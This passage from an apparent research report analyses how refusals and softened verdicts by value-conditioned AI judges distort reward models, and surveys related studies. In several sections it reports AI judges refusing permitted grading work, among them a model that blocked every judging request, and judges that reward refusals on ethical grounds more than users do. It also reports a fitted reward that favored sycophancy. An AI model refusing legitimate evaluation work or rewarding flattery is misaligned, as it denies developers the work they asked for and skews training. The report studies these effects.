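A developer can also send refused comparisons to a second model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cascade in which any invalid output from the first judge goes to a fallback judge. If the fallback also fails, the researchers count an error. They never repair an invalid output or rerun the judge for a better answer. These are good rules for a test of accuracy, where the correct answer is the same for both judges. But in a value-conditioned pipeline, the fallback needs to judge from the same standpoint as the judge it replaces.

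If it applies its default values instead, and prefers A in only 20 percent of comparisons, A's share is

p = 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q

With 30 percent refusals, the share is 62 percent and the gap is 0.49, much smaller than with ties. At 50 percent refusals the preference disappears, and above that the reward model learns to prefer B. The same formula describes leakage, where the judge silently uses its own values in a share q of comparisons.

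Random mistakes can shrink the gap just as much. If the judge flipped 30 percent of its labels by chance, A would again win 62 percent. A developer who knew the error rate could undo this:

(0.62 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 2 × 0.30) = 0.80

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes using a sample of human labels to correct evaluation scores for a judge's errors, and adding confidence intervals. A single correction for the whole data set would not work well for a fallback judge, because its errors fall on the subjects the first judge refused.

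Collecting more labels would not help either, since the developer would only measure the 62 percent more precisely. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that a large set of labels approaches the intended preference only if each label is a noisy sample of it.

A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) models a judge with partly different values more realistically. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and a biased model labels pairs using those weights plus a shift in one direction. The larger the shift, the more labels disagree with the true preference. A secular fallback judge probably shares many of a Catholic judge's standards, such as accuracy and kindness, so it would do little harm on ordinary questions and the most harm on contested ones, which are also the most likely to reach it.

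### How far off could the labels be?

A developer usually doesn't know why verdicts are missing but can still calculate the two extremes. Suppose the judge refuses 30 of 100 comparisons and chooses A in 56 of the other 70. A's true share is 56 percent if every missing verdict would have gone to B, and 86 percent if every one would have gone to A. The reward gap between A and B therefore lies between 0.24, which is almost no preference, and 1.82, which is a strong one.

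If a judge refuses 5 times out of 100 and picks A in 76 of the other 95 verdicts, the true share for A lies between 76 and 81 percent, and the reward gap lies between 1.15 and 1.45. Rare refusals add little uncertainty, whatever their cause, provided the verdicts the judge does give are faithful.

Two studies have published ranges of this kind. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often Sonnet gave the same verdict when they reworded the prompt. Because some verdicts were missing, they could only place the rate between 49 and 75 percent. Timoneda estimated how far each system's position on abortion shifted toward the user's for each step in the user's ideology from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. For GPT-5.5, which took a position in nearly all replies, the estimate was 0.79 points on a ten-point scale, with worst-case limits of 0.32 and 1.08. For Claude Opus 4.8, which rarely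 took a position, the estimate was 0.30, with limits of −2.55 and 2.59, so even the direction of the shift is uncertain.

The surest way to narrow the range is to have people who know the standpoint judge a random sample of the refused pairs. A sample of 100 would give A's share of the refused pairs to within about 10 percentage points. If refusals make up 30 percent of the data, that narrows A's overall share to within about 3 points.

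The judge's internal activations might also help. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 46 percent of the time, but small classifiers trained on their internal activations reached 85 percent. Removing the influence of length and other surface features lowered that figure to 69 percent. In one experiment, a small model trained on the classifier's labels scored 0.787 on a human-labeled test, compared with 0.463 for one trained on the judge's verdicts and 0.825 for one trained on human labels.

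So a judge can hold information that its verdict doesn't reflect. Nobody has shown that a classifier can recover a Catholic verdict that a judge declines to give, and training the classifier would still require labels from people who know Catholic teaching. The advantage also disappeared when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

### Verdicts read from probabilities

Some developers never see a refusal because they read the judge's probabilities for the letters "A" and "B" instead of letting it write. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.90 to "I", the first word of a refusal, 0.06 to "A" and 0.04 to "B". Scaling the two letters' probabilities to sum to one gives a label of 0.6 for A, which looks like a mild preference.

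In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested such forced readings by asking five small open-weight judges to compare two responses and reply with a single character. Three Qwen3 judges would have begun with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49 percent of pairs in one benchmark, while the Llama and Phi judges nearly always began with a verdict. The researchers took the more probable of the two verdict characters anyway and compared it with the conclusion the judge reached when it could write freely.

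On the 924 pairs where the judge would not have begun with a verdict, swapping the order of the responses reversed the forced verdict 90 percent of the time and the written verdict 47 percent of the time. When the forced verdict reversed, the judge had almost always picked whichever response came first. The choice of method changed overall accuracy by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so an accuracy test could easily miss the problem. These judges were probably starting to reason about technical questions rather than refusing, and forcing a verdict from a judge that is actually refusing might produce different results.

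If a judge picks the first answer shown when forced to give a verdict it would have refused, the order of the answers determines the effect on the reward. With 30 percent refusals and a random order, the forced verdicts split evenly and act as ties, so the reward gap between A and B is 0.895. If the software always shows A first, A wins all the refused comparisons and the gap rises to 1.82. If it always shows B first, the gap falls to 0.24. Showing every pair in both orders removes the bias toward either answer, but the gap is still smaller than it would be without refusals. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge would have begun with a valid verdict, which requires no human labels and little computation.

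Developers sometimes move labels toward 50 percent on purpose, as Bai and colleagues did when their judge reasoned before choosing. Keeping the judge's probabilities between 20 and 80 percent improved results slightly, and the range they adopted, 40 to 60 percent, improved them further. When the judge chose without reasoning, using its probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

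With the tighter limits, a judge that confidently prefers A in 80 percent of comparisons produces an average label of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the gap is 0.241. Even a unanimous judge can't produce a gap above ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405. The limits affect every standpoint alike, but refusals still favor one over another. If 30 percent of the labels are ties, the average is 0.542 and the gap is 0.168, which is 30 percent smaller. The ties are also harder to notice, because a label of 0.5 now differs from a confident verdict by only 0.1.

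### Softened scores

A softened verdict does no damage if the developer records only which answer won, because scores of 6 for A and 5 for B produce the same label as scores of 9 and 2. If the software turns close scores into ties, softening has the same effect as a refusal recorded as a tie. If the software uses probabilities, a judge that assigns A 0.6 when 0.8 was right cuts the reward gap between the answers, measured in log-odds, from 1.386 to 0.405.

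Scores matter more directly in systems without a reward model. In group relative policy optimization, a common method of reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several answers to the same prompt and the software standardizes their scores:

standardized score = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a faithful Catholic judge would score four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8. The table shows the reward the assistant learns from when the judge does not give these scores.

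| Judge's behavior | Scores | Standardized scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Moves every score halfway to 5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Moves every score three quarters of the way to 5, then rounds | 4, 5, 5, 6 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Marks down only the best answer | 2, 4, 6, 6 | −1.51, −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 |
| Refuses to score the best answer, which then gets 0 | 2, 4, 6, 0 | −0.45, 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 |

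Uniform compression cancels when scores are standardized, because it shrinks the differences between scores and the standard deviation by the same factor. But it can make differences small enough for rounding to erase, as in the third row, and the assistant learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. Standardizing also magnifies the judge's random errors if they did not shrink along with its scores.

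When a judge compresses scores unevenly, the effect doesn't cancel out. If it marks down only the most faithful answer, that answer loses its advantage over the next best. Refusing to score that answer is far worse if the refusal is recorded as a zero, because the assistant then learns to avoid the answer it should have learned to give. Leaving the answer out of the group would avoid the penalty, but the assistant would learn nothing from it.

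Even uniform softening can change which answer scores higher when a developer averages the scores of several judges. Suppose the Catholic judge gives answer A an 8 and answer B a 2, and the secular judge gives A a 2 and B an 8. The answers tie at 5. If the Catholic judge moves its scores halfway to the middle, to 6.5 and 3.5, A averages 4.25 and B averages 5.75. Standardizing those averages would still leave B ahead, so the developer has to standardize each judge's scores before combining them.

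### From the reward gap to the trained model

A smaller reward gap changes how often the trained assistant gives each kind of answer. The number β sets the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the assistant's starting point. Liu, Ge and Zhu give the standard formula for the best model under this arrangement, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward ÷ β). For two answers this becomes

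odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(d ÷ β)

The next table uses β = 0.5 and covers only answers A and B. One assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, and the other starts out giving A 5 percent of the time.

| Refusals and how the developer handles them | Reward gap | A after training, from 50% | A after training, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 1.386 | 94% | 46% |
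| 5% of comparisons, as ties | 1.295 | 93% | 41% |
| 30% of comparisons, as ties | 0.895 | 86% | 24% |
| Half of A verdicts, dropped | 0.693 | 80% | 17% |
| 30% of comparisons, to a default judge | 0.490 | 73% | 12% |
| Three quarters of A verdicts, dropped | 0 | 50% | 5% |

The same loss of reward has a larger effect when the assistant initially leans strongly against the standpoint. With 30 percent of the labels recorded as ties, the assistant that starts at 50 percent ends 8 points lower than it would have without refusals, and the one that starts at 5 percent ends 22 points lower. A disfavored standpoint could therefore be at a disadvantage in two ways, because its judge refuses more often and the assistant has further to move.

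The size of β also matters. At β = 1, an assistant that starts at 50 percent ends at 80 percent, the judge's own rate. A smaller β means a lighter penalty, which exaggerates the preference, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* finds that this distortion worsens as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the assistant gives A almost every time with or without the 30 percent of ties, so a smaller gap makes little difference. But if the Catholic judge refuses 60 percent of comparisons and a default judge decides them, the gap reverses to −0.24, and at the same β the assistant ends up giving A only 8 percent of the time.

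These figures describe an ideal endpoint that real training usually doesn't reach, and an assistant can write many answers besides A and B. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the labels without a separate reward model. There, β times the change in the assistant's log-odds replaces the reward gap, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains. The method doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry rule, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), so a developer can use a rule that allows ties here too.

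### What to record for each standpoint

A developer can choose a sensible way to handle refusals only if the pipeline keeps them separate from other failures. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24 percent of one judge's verdicts were missing because the length limit cut off its replies before the verdict. Raising the limit would fix that problem but not a refusal.

The researchers recommend requiring judges to reply in a fixed structure, with an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. For a value-conditioned judge, the verdict options should also include "declined". Otherwise a judge that won't decide has to choose an answer or call a tie.

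For each standpoint, the pipeline should keep the following:

- The judge's first reply to every prompt, saved before any retry, with the model version and the exact instruction.
- The outcome: a verdict, an honest tie, a refusal, a non-answer, an unreadable or cut-off reply, or a block by an outside filter.
- The topic of each comparison and the order in which the judge saw the answers.
- The original scores or probabilities, including the total probability on valid verdicts, from before any scaling, limits or standardizing.
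- Whatever label or score the software put in place of a missing verdict, with a mark to show that it came from the software.
- Verdicts from people who know the standpoint, on random samples of both the refused and the completed comparisons.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges, separately reports how often each judge gave a usable verdict and how often it followed the requested format. Bellibatlu and colleagues also count how often a judge refuses under one wording of a prompt and answers under another. That count would be useful for testing standpoints, because if a judge refuses only some paraphrases of a standpoint, changing the prompt would help more than adding a fallback judge.

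A short summary for a standpoint might list the outcomes of 1,000 comparisons as 640 verdicts, 60 ties, 250 refusals, and 50 answers lost to length limits and filters. If 512 of the 640 verdicts favored A, the usual figure for A's share would be 80 percent. If each tie counts as half a win, the 300 missing verdicts mean A's true share could be anywhere from 54 to 84 percent. Publishing that range beside the corresponding range for the opposing standpoint would show whether refusals are common enough to matter.

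## Do the effects appear in reward models and trained models?

Some of the effects do appear in reward models and trained models. Model judges favor refusals on ethical grounds more than human users do, and several reward models have scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. A 2026 experiment also shows that political weights in a reward and biases in preference labels can carry through to the trained model. But none of these studies tests how a judge's refusals to give a verdict affect the model trained on its judgments, so the losses calculated in the previous section are still predictions.

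### Judges and refusals on ethical grounds

A model that never refuses to judge can still reward other models for refusing. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B with those of people on 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a platform where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. A classifier identified ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality; technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no live data; and disclaimers attached to an answer.

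The table shows how often each type of answer won. The figures in brackets count a tie as half a win.

| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | 8% (28.5%) | 31% (40.5%) | 27% (34.5%) |
| Technical refusal | 16% (35.5%) | 27% (34%) | 24% (28.5%) |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% (52%) | 46% (50%) | 49% (50%) |
| Ordinary answer | 36% (51.5%) | 46% (50.5%) | 50% (51.5%) |

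Pasch emphasizes win rates, and ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as the judge as they did with users. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because the model judges called far fewer ties. When two models both decline a request, users probably tend to call it a tie, while a judge that picks a winner credits one of the refusals with a win. Counting ties as half a win removes this effect, and GPT-4o then scores ethical refusals 12 points higher than users do, and Llama 6 points higher. Neither judge rated technical refusals more favorably than users did, so the gap depends at least partly on the ethical reason for refusing.

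The judges may sometimes have been right, since some of the requests were presumably harmful, and the opinion of a user who wanted help with one would be weak evidence about whether the model should have refused. Pasch takes no position on whether the users or the judges were better at evaluating refusals. Both judges also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Neither judge favored responses for including disclaimers. If that holds for religious and political advice, a model trained on such judgments would be more likely to learn extra refusals than extra hedging.

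Reward models, which can't refuse because they only output a score, show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Among replies that withheld something, they liked partial compliance most, which gives general information without usable details and doesn't state a refusal. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The study's six reward models undervalued partial compliance and often reinforced the direct or explained refusals that people disliked.

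Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that reward models favored vague answers much more than people did. They rewrote answers to 100 research questions, mostly about language technology, so that the two answers in each pair differed mainly in how specific they were. The four reward models they tested disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of these pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, also favored the vague versions more than people did.

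These two results seem to conflict, since partial compliance is deliberately vague. Perhaps reward models favor broad claims that sound thorough but not replies that withhold what the user asked for. The second result may not apply to moral advice, because vagueness is a defect in an answer to a research question but might be tactful in one about a marriage.

### How caution can override a standpoint

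Suppose the couple who asked about living together gets two replies. One advises them to wait and gives the Church's reasons. The other declines to advise on a moral choice and suggests they talk to someone they trust. Catholic reviewers would usually want the first, because Church teaching answers the couple's question. A judge that gives credit for declining on ethical grounds is applying a second standard that conflicts with the one the developer assigned.

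Pasch's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4o favors refusals more than users do by about 0.53 in log-odds, the scale on which reward gaps are measured. If Catholic reviewers preferred the direct answer 80 percent of the time, a judge with the same added preference for refusals would prefer it about 70 percent of the time. With Llama's smaller difference, the figure would be 75 percent. These estimates assume that the preference carries over unchanged to religious advice, which Pasch did not test.

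On these numbers, caution weakens the assigned standpoint without reversing it. But the effect may differ between standpoints. For example, "This is your own decision" is a cautious reply to a question about cohabitation, and close to what many secular progressives would say. The same preference for caution could therefore move a Catholic judge away from its standpoint while having little effect on a secular judge.

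*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "normative smuggling" for cases where a model replaces the user's criteria with its own and the result looks neutral. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it doesn't measure how often this happens. A developer can test for it by adding pairs of replies, one direct and faithful to the standpoint and one that politely declines, and checking whether the judge chooses as reviewers from that standpoint do.

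### Where judges place the political center

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested three judges, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on one clearly left-leaning text, one clearly right-leaning text and one balanced text. Each judge scored the texts on a scale from −100 (fully right) to +100 (fully left). The average scores were +50.1 for the left-leaning text, −62.3 for the right-leaning text and +15.5 for the balanced text.

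The judges could evidently tell the three texts apart. They gave the balanced text similar scores, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Khetan and Khetan conclude that current judges don't place political neutrality exactly at the center and "strongly penalize right responses".

The second conclusion doesn't follow. The scale measures a text's political position, not its quality, so the scores of −62.3 and +50.1 are not a penalty and a reward. The right-leaning text may have been the more extreme of the two, but there is no way to tell from one text of each kind without human ratings.

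The scoring method could also explain why the balanced text scored left of zero. The judges rated each text on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative, and the software combined the ratings. The liberal traits appear to include openness and nuanced pragmatism, and the conservative traits appear to include moral certainty. A text that weighs both sides would score high on nuance and low on certainty, which would move it left whatever it concluded.

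In tests of value-conditioned judges, a Catholic verdict would score as more conservative on such a scale when the judge stated it firmly than when the judge hedged, even if the verdict was the same. Testing whether a judge prefers one side instead requires asking it to choose the better of two equally well-written answers that reach opposite conclusions.

### Political lean in reward models

An early study of reward models, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), came closer to that design. The researchers gave three open reward models pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, and all three gave higher rewards to the left-leaning ones. They then trained new reward models on data sets meant to teach only truthfulness, after removing the explicitly political content they found. These models also favored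 the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases.

Fulay and colleagues show that a reward model can acquire a political lean without political labels, but their result doesn't identify the source. Some left-leaning statements may fit the evidence better, the filter may have missed some political content, or the lean may come from the language model each reward model was built on.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions. Elle then converted each model's scores into a distribution of opinion and compared it with the answers of 60 social groups. The models most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people with strong political ideologies less well.

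Two of the three reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested came from the same developers as models in Elle's study. Similar reward models can therefore favor left-leaning statements and still resemble Southerners on surveys. Surveys include many questions about daily life and science, on which party matters less. Matching a group's distribution of answers is also different from preferring one statement to another.

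Elle also tried to steer the reward models by describing a person in the prompt or telling the model to answer as a member of a group. Neither method reliably brought the scores closer to that group's real opinions, and most models matched people better without steering. This suggests that writing "apply Catholic moral teaching" above the text is unlikely to make an ordinary reward model judge from a Catholic standpoint. A developer would have to train the model on labels that reflect that standpoint. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models might respond better to steering.

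A reward model's scores depend on the language model it is built from as well as on the preference labels used to train it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten reward models by having them score single-word replies to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on identical preference data, and it was already present in the underlying language models.

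The same study reports differences on moral themes, with Gemma-based models ranking words about loyalty and sanctity higher and Llama-based ones ranking words about authority and fairness higher. This evidence is weaker than the result for relationships and achievement, which reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, as a real preference should. The pattern for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so the models may just treat some of these words as more likely in any answer. Ranking single words is very different from judging advice to a couple, but two developers who bought the same Catholic labels and started from different base models could end up with somewhat different rewards.

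Survey answers collected by Törnberg and Schimmel suggested that the models people use lean left on average too. Stray and colleagues found that most models' default answers won more approval from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side, although the gap varied by issue. Neither study shows that judges or reward models caused the lean, which pretraining, human raters or written policies could also have produced.

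### Training with different political weights

Researchers can find out what a reward does by training the same model on several versions of it. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, trained a model on a constitution drafted with about 1,000 Americans and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. Both constitutions were general documents meant for everyone, so the comparison provides little evidence about opposed standpoints.

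Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, came closer. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to break Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, and kept the 89 relevant to their tests. Three open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, scored candidate answers on these criteria. Each model also ranked the same answers when given the whole constitution, and the researchers found the weights on the criteria that best reproduced its rankings.

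Two of the criteria measure how fully an answer argues the liberal side and the conservative side. The researchers changed only the weights on those two:

new reward = original reward + (β ÷ 2) × s × (conservative score − liberal score)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate answers, and β sets the direction and strength of the change. An answer whose conservative score is one point above its liberal score gains half a standard deviation at β = 1 and loses the same amount at β = −1. For each setting, the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer to each of 1,000 political questions and trained the model to imitate those answers.

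All three models became more conservative as β rose. The shift also appeared on subjects left out of the training questions, including abortion, gender and sexuality, and religion in public life. Gemma and Qwen covered at least the whole range of political lean the researchers found among existing models. Changing the political weights had little effect on how harmful the answers were. This is some evidence that a developer can change a model's outlook without weakening its safety training.

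This is good but limited evidence that a trained model follows the values in its reward. The researchers ran each setting once, and another language model measured the political lean. The models learned by imitating selected answers, not through reinforcement learning, which can push a model much harder toward what the reward favors. A weight on conservative arguments is also much simpler than a value system. A Catholic reward, for example, would need criteria for many separate teachings, some of which American conservatives reject.

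The judges in this experiment also had an easier task than a value-conditioned judge has. They reported how strongly an answer argued for each side, and the researchers used a formula to decide whether that counted for or against the answer. Like the judges in POLI-SHIFT and Timoneda's experiment, they could describe a position without endorsing it. A developer who gets many refusals could copy this design by asking the judge how closely each answer follows Church teaching, then using software to favor the answers that score higher. This wouldn't help if the judge misunderstood the teaching or gave unfairly low scores to the most faithful answers.

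### Distorted judgments that reached the reward

In the same experiments, when Gemma ranked answers by the constitution, the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. The sycophancy weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. So a judge given the full text of a standard can still produce a reward that contradicts part of it. The researchers could see and correct the problem because sycophancy had its own weight, whereas in an ordinary reward model it would have been hidden.

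The second result is that bias in preference labels can carry over to the trained model. Gaebler and colleagues had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They flipped each preference label that went against gender stereotypes with a set probability, which they raised in steps from 0 to 100 percent. Models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations as the share of flipped labels grew. The effect spread to movie recommendations, which the altered labels didn't cover.

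Models trained with the rubric-based reward changed little. The rubric could record that a model treated men and women differently but not which of them benefited, so the reward could not directly learn the stereotype. The same limitation is a problem for anyone training on an unusual standpoint, because a rubric with no criterion for the Catholic view of marriage would also filter out the preferences of a judge who faithfully applied that view.

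Flipped labels most resemble the result of a developer sending refused cases to a judge with opposite values. They distort the data more than ties or missing labels do, so the experiment confirms that one-sided errors can reach the trained model, but it doesn't measure how much damage ordinary refusals would do.

### What happened to the refused verdicts

Unusually, Gaebler and colleagues report failed judgments. When a model refused to grade an answer or returned something unreadable, they tried again with more randomness or a higher length limit. They retried with more randomness for 1 of about 2.35 million grades from Gemma, 2 from Qwen and 5,333 (about 0.2 percent) from GPT-OSS. When choosing what to train on, they left out candidate answers that still had missing grades.

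At those rates, refusals can hardly have affected the results. But the counts combine refusals with unreadable replies, and the paper doesn't break them down by criterion. The released data mark which grades came from retries, so readers could check whether GPT-OSS failed more often when grading conservative arguments than liberal ones.

Sometimes a model refuses so often that researchers can't use it as a judge. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt et al., 2026), a study of how Gemini and ChatGPT moderate sensitive statements, used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku as judges. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, the researchers had also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it blocked every judging request on safety grounds, while the other two models completed them all. If developers of value-conditioned judges also drop models that refuse, the remaining models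 will be those willing to apply the standpoint, which may not be those that understand it best.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains the same model on a judge's refused verdicts handled in different ways. Such an experiment would start with a judge that refuses a fair number of comparisons under a Catholic instruction. Catholic reviewers would then label the refused pairs, and the researchers would train four copies of one model:

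| Copy | Labels it learns from |
|---|---|
| Repaired | The judge's verdicts, plus the reviewers' labels for the refused pairs |
| Kept | The judge's verdicts, with each refusal recorded as a tie |
| Dropped | The judge's verdicts only |
| Random loss | The repaired labels, minus as many randomly chosen pairs as the judge refused |

The last copy separates the effect of having less data from the effect of losing particular kinds of comparison. If the "dropped" copy gave less faithful Catholic advice than the "random loss" copy, the difference would be due to which verdicts were missing, not how many.

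The researchers would repeat all of this under a secular progressive instruction, to see whether refusals disadvantage one standpoint more than the other. Given what Christian and colleagues found, they would also need to use at least two base models, and they would need to train each copy several times. People who hold each standpoint should judge the final advice, since a language model might miss the same things as the first judge.

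Recent judges may refuse too rarely for the differences to be detectable. In the worked example from the previous section, recording 30 percent of comparisons as ties lowered the share of answers advising the couple to wait from 94 to 86 percent. About 200 test questions per copy would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop. If the judge refuses 5 percent of comparisons, the drop is about one point, and detecting it would take roughly 8,000 questions per copy, before allowing for differences between training runs.

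The researchers could avoid this problem by creating the refusals themselves, much as Gaebler and colleagues created gender bias in their labels. They would start with a complete set of verdicts checked by Catholic reviewers and remove 5, 15, 30 and 60 percent of them, first at random and then mostly from comparisons that the more Catholic answer had won. This would show how many verdicts can be missing before the trained model changes noticeably. Counting real refusals in developers' logs would show whether any judge refuses nearly that often.
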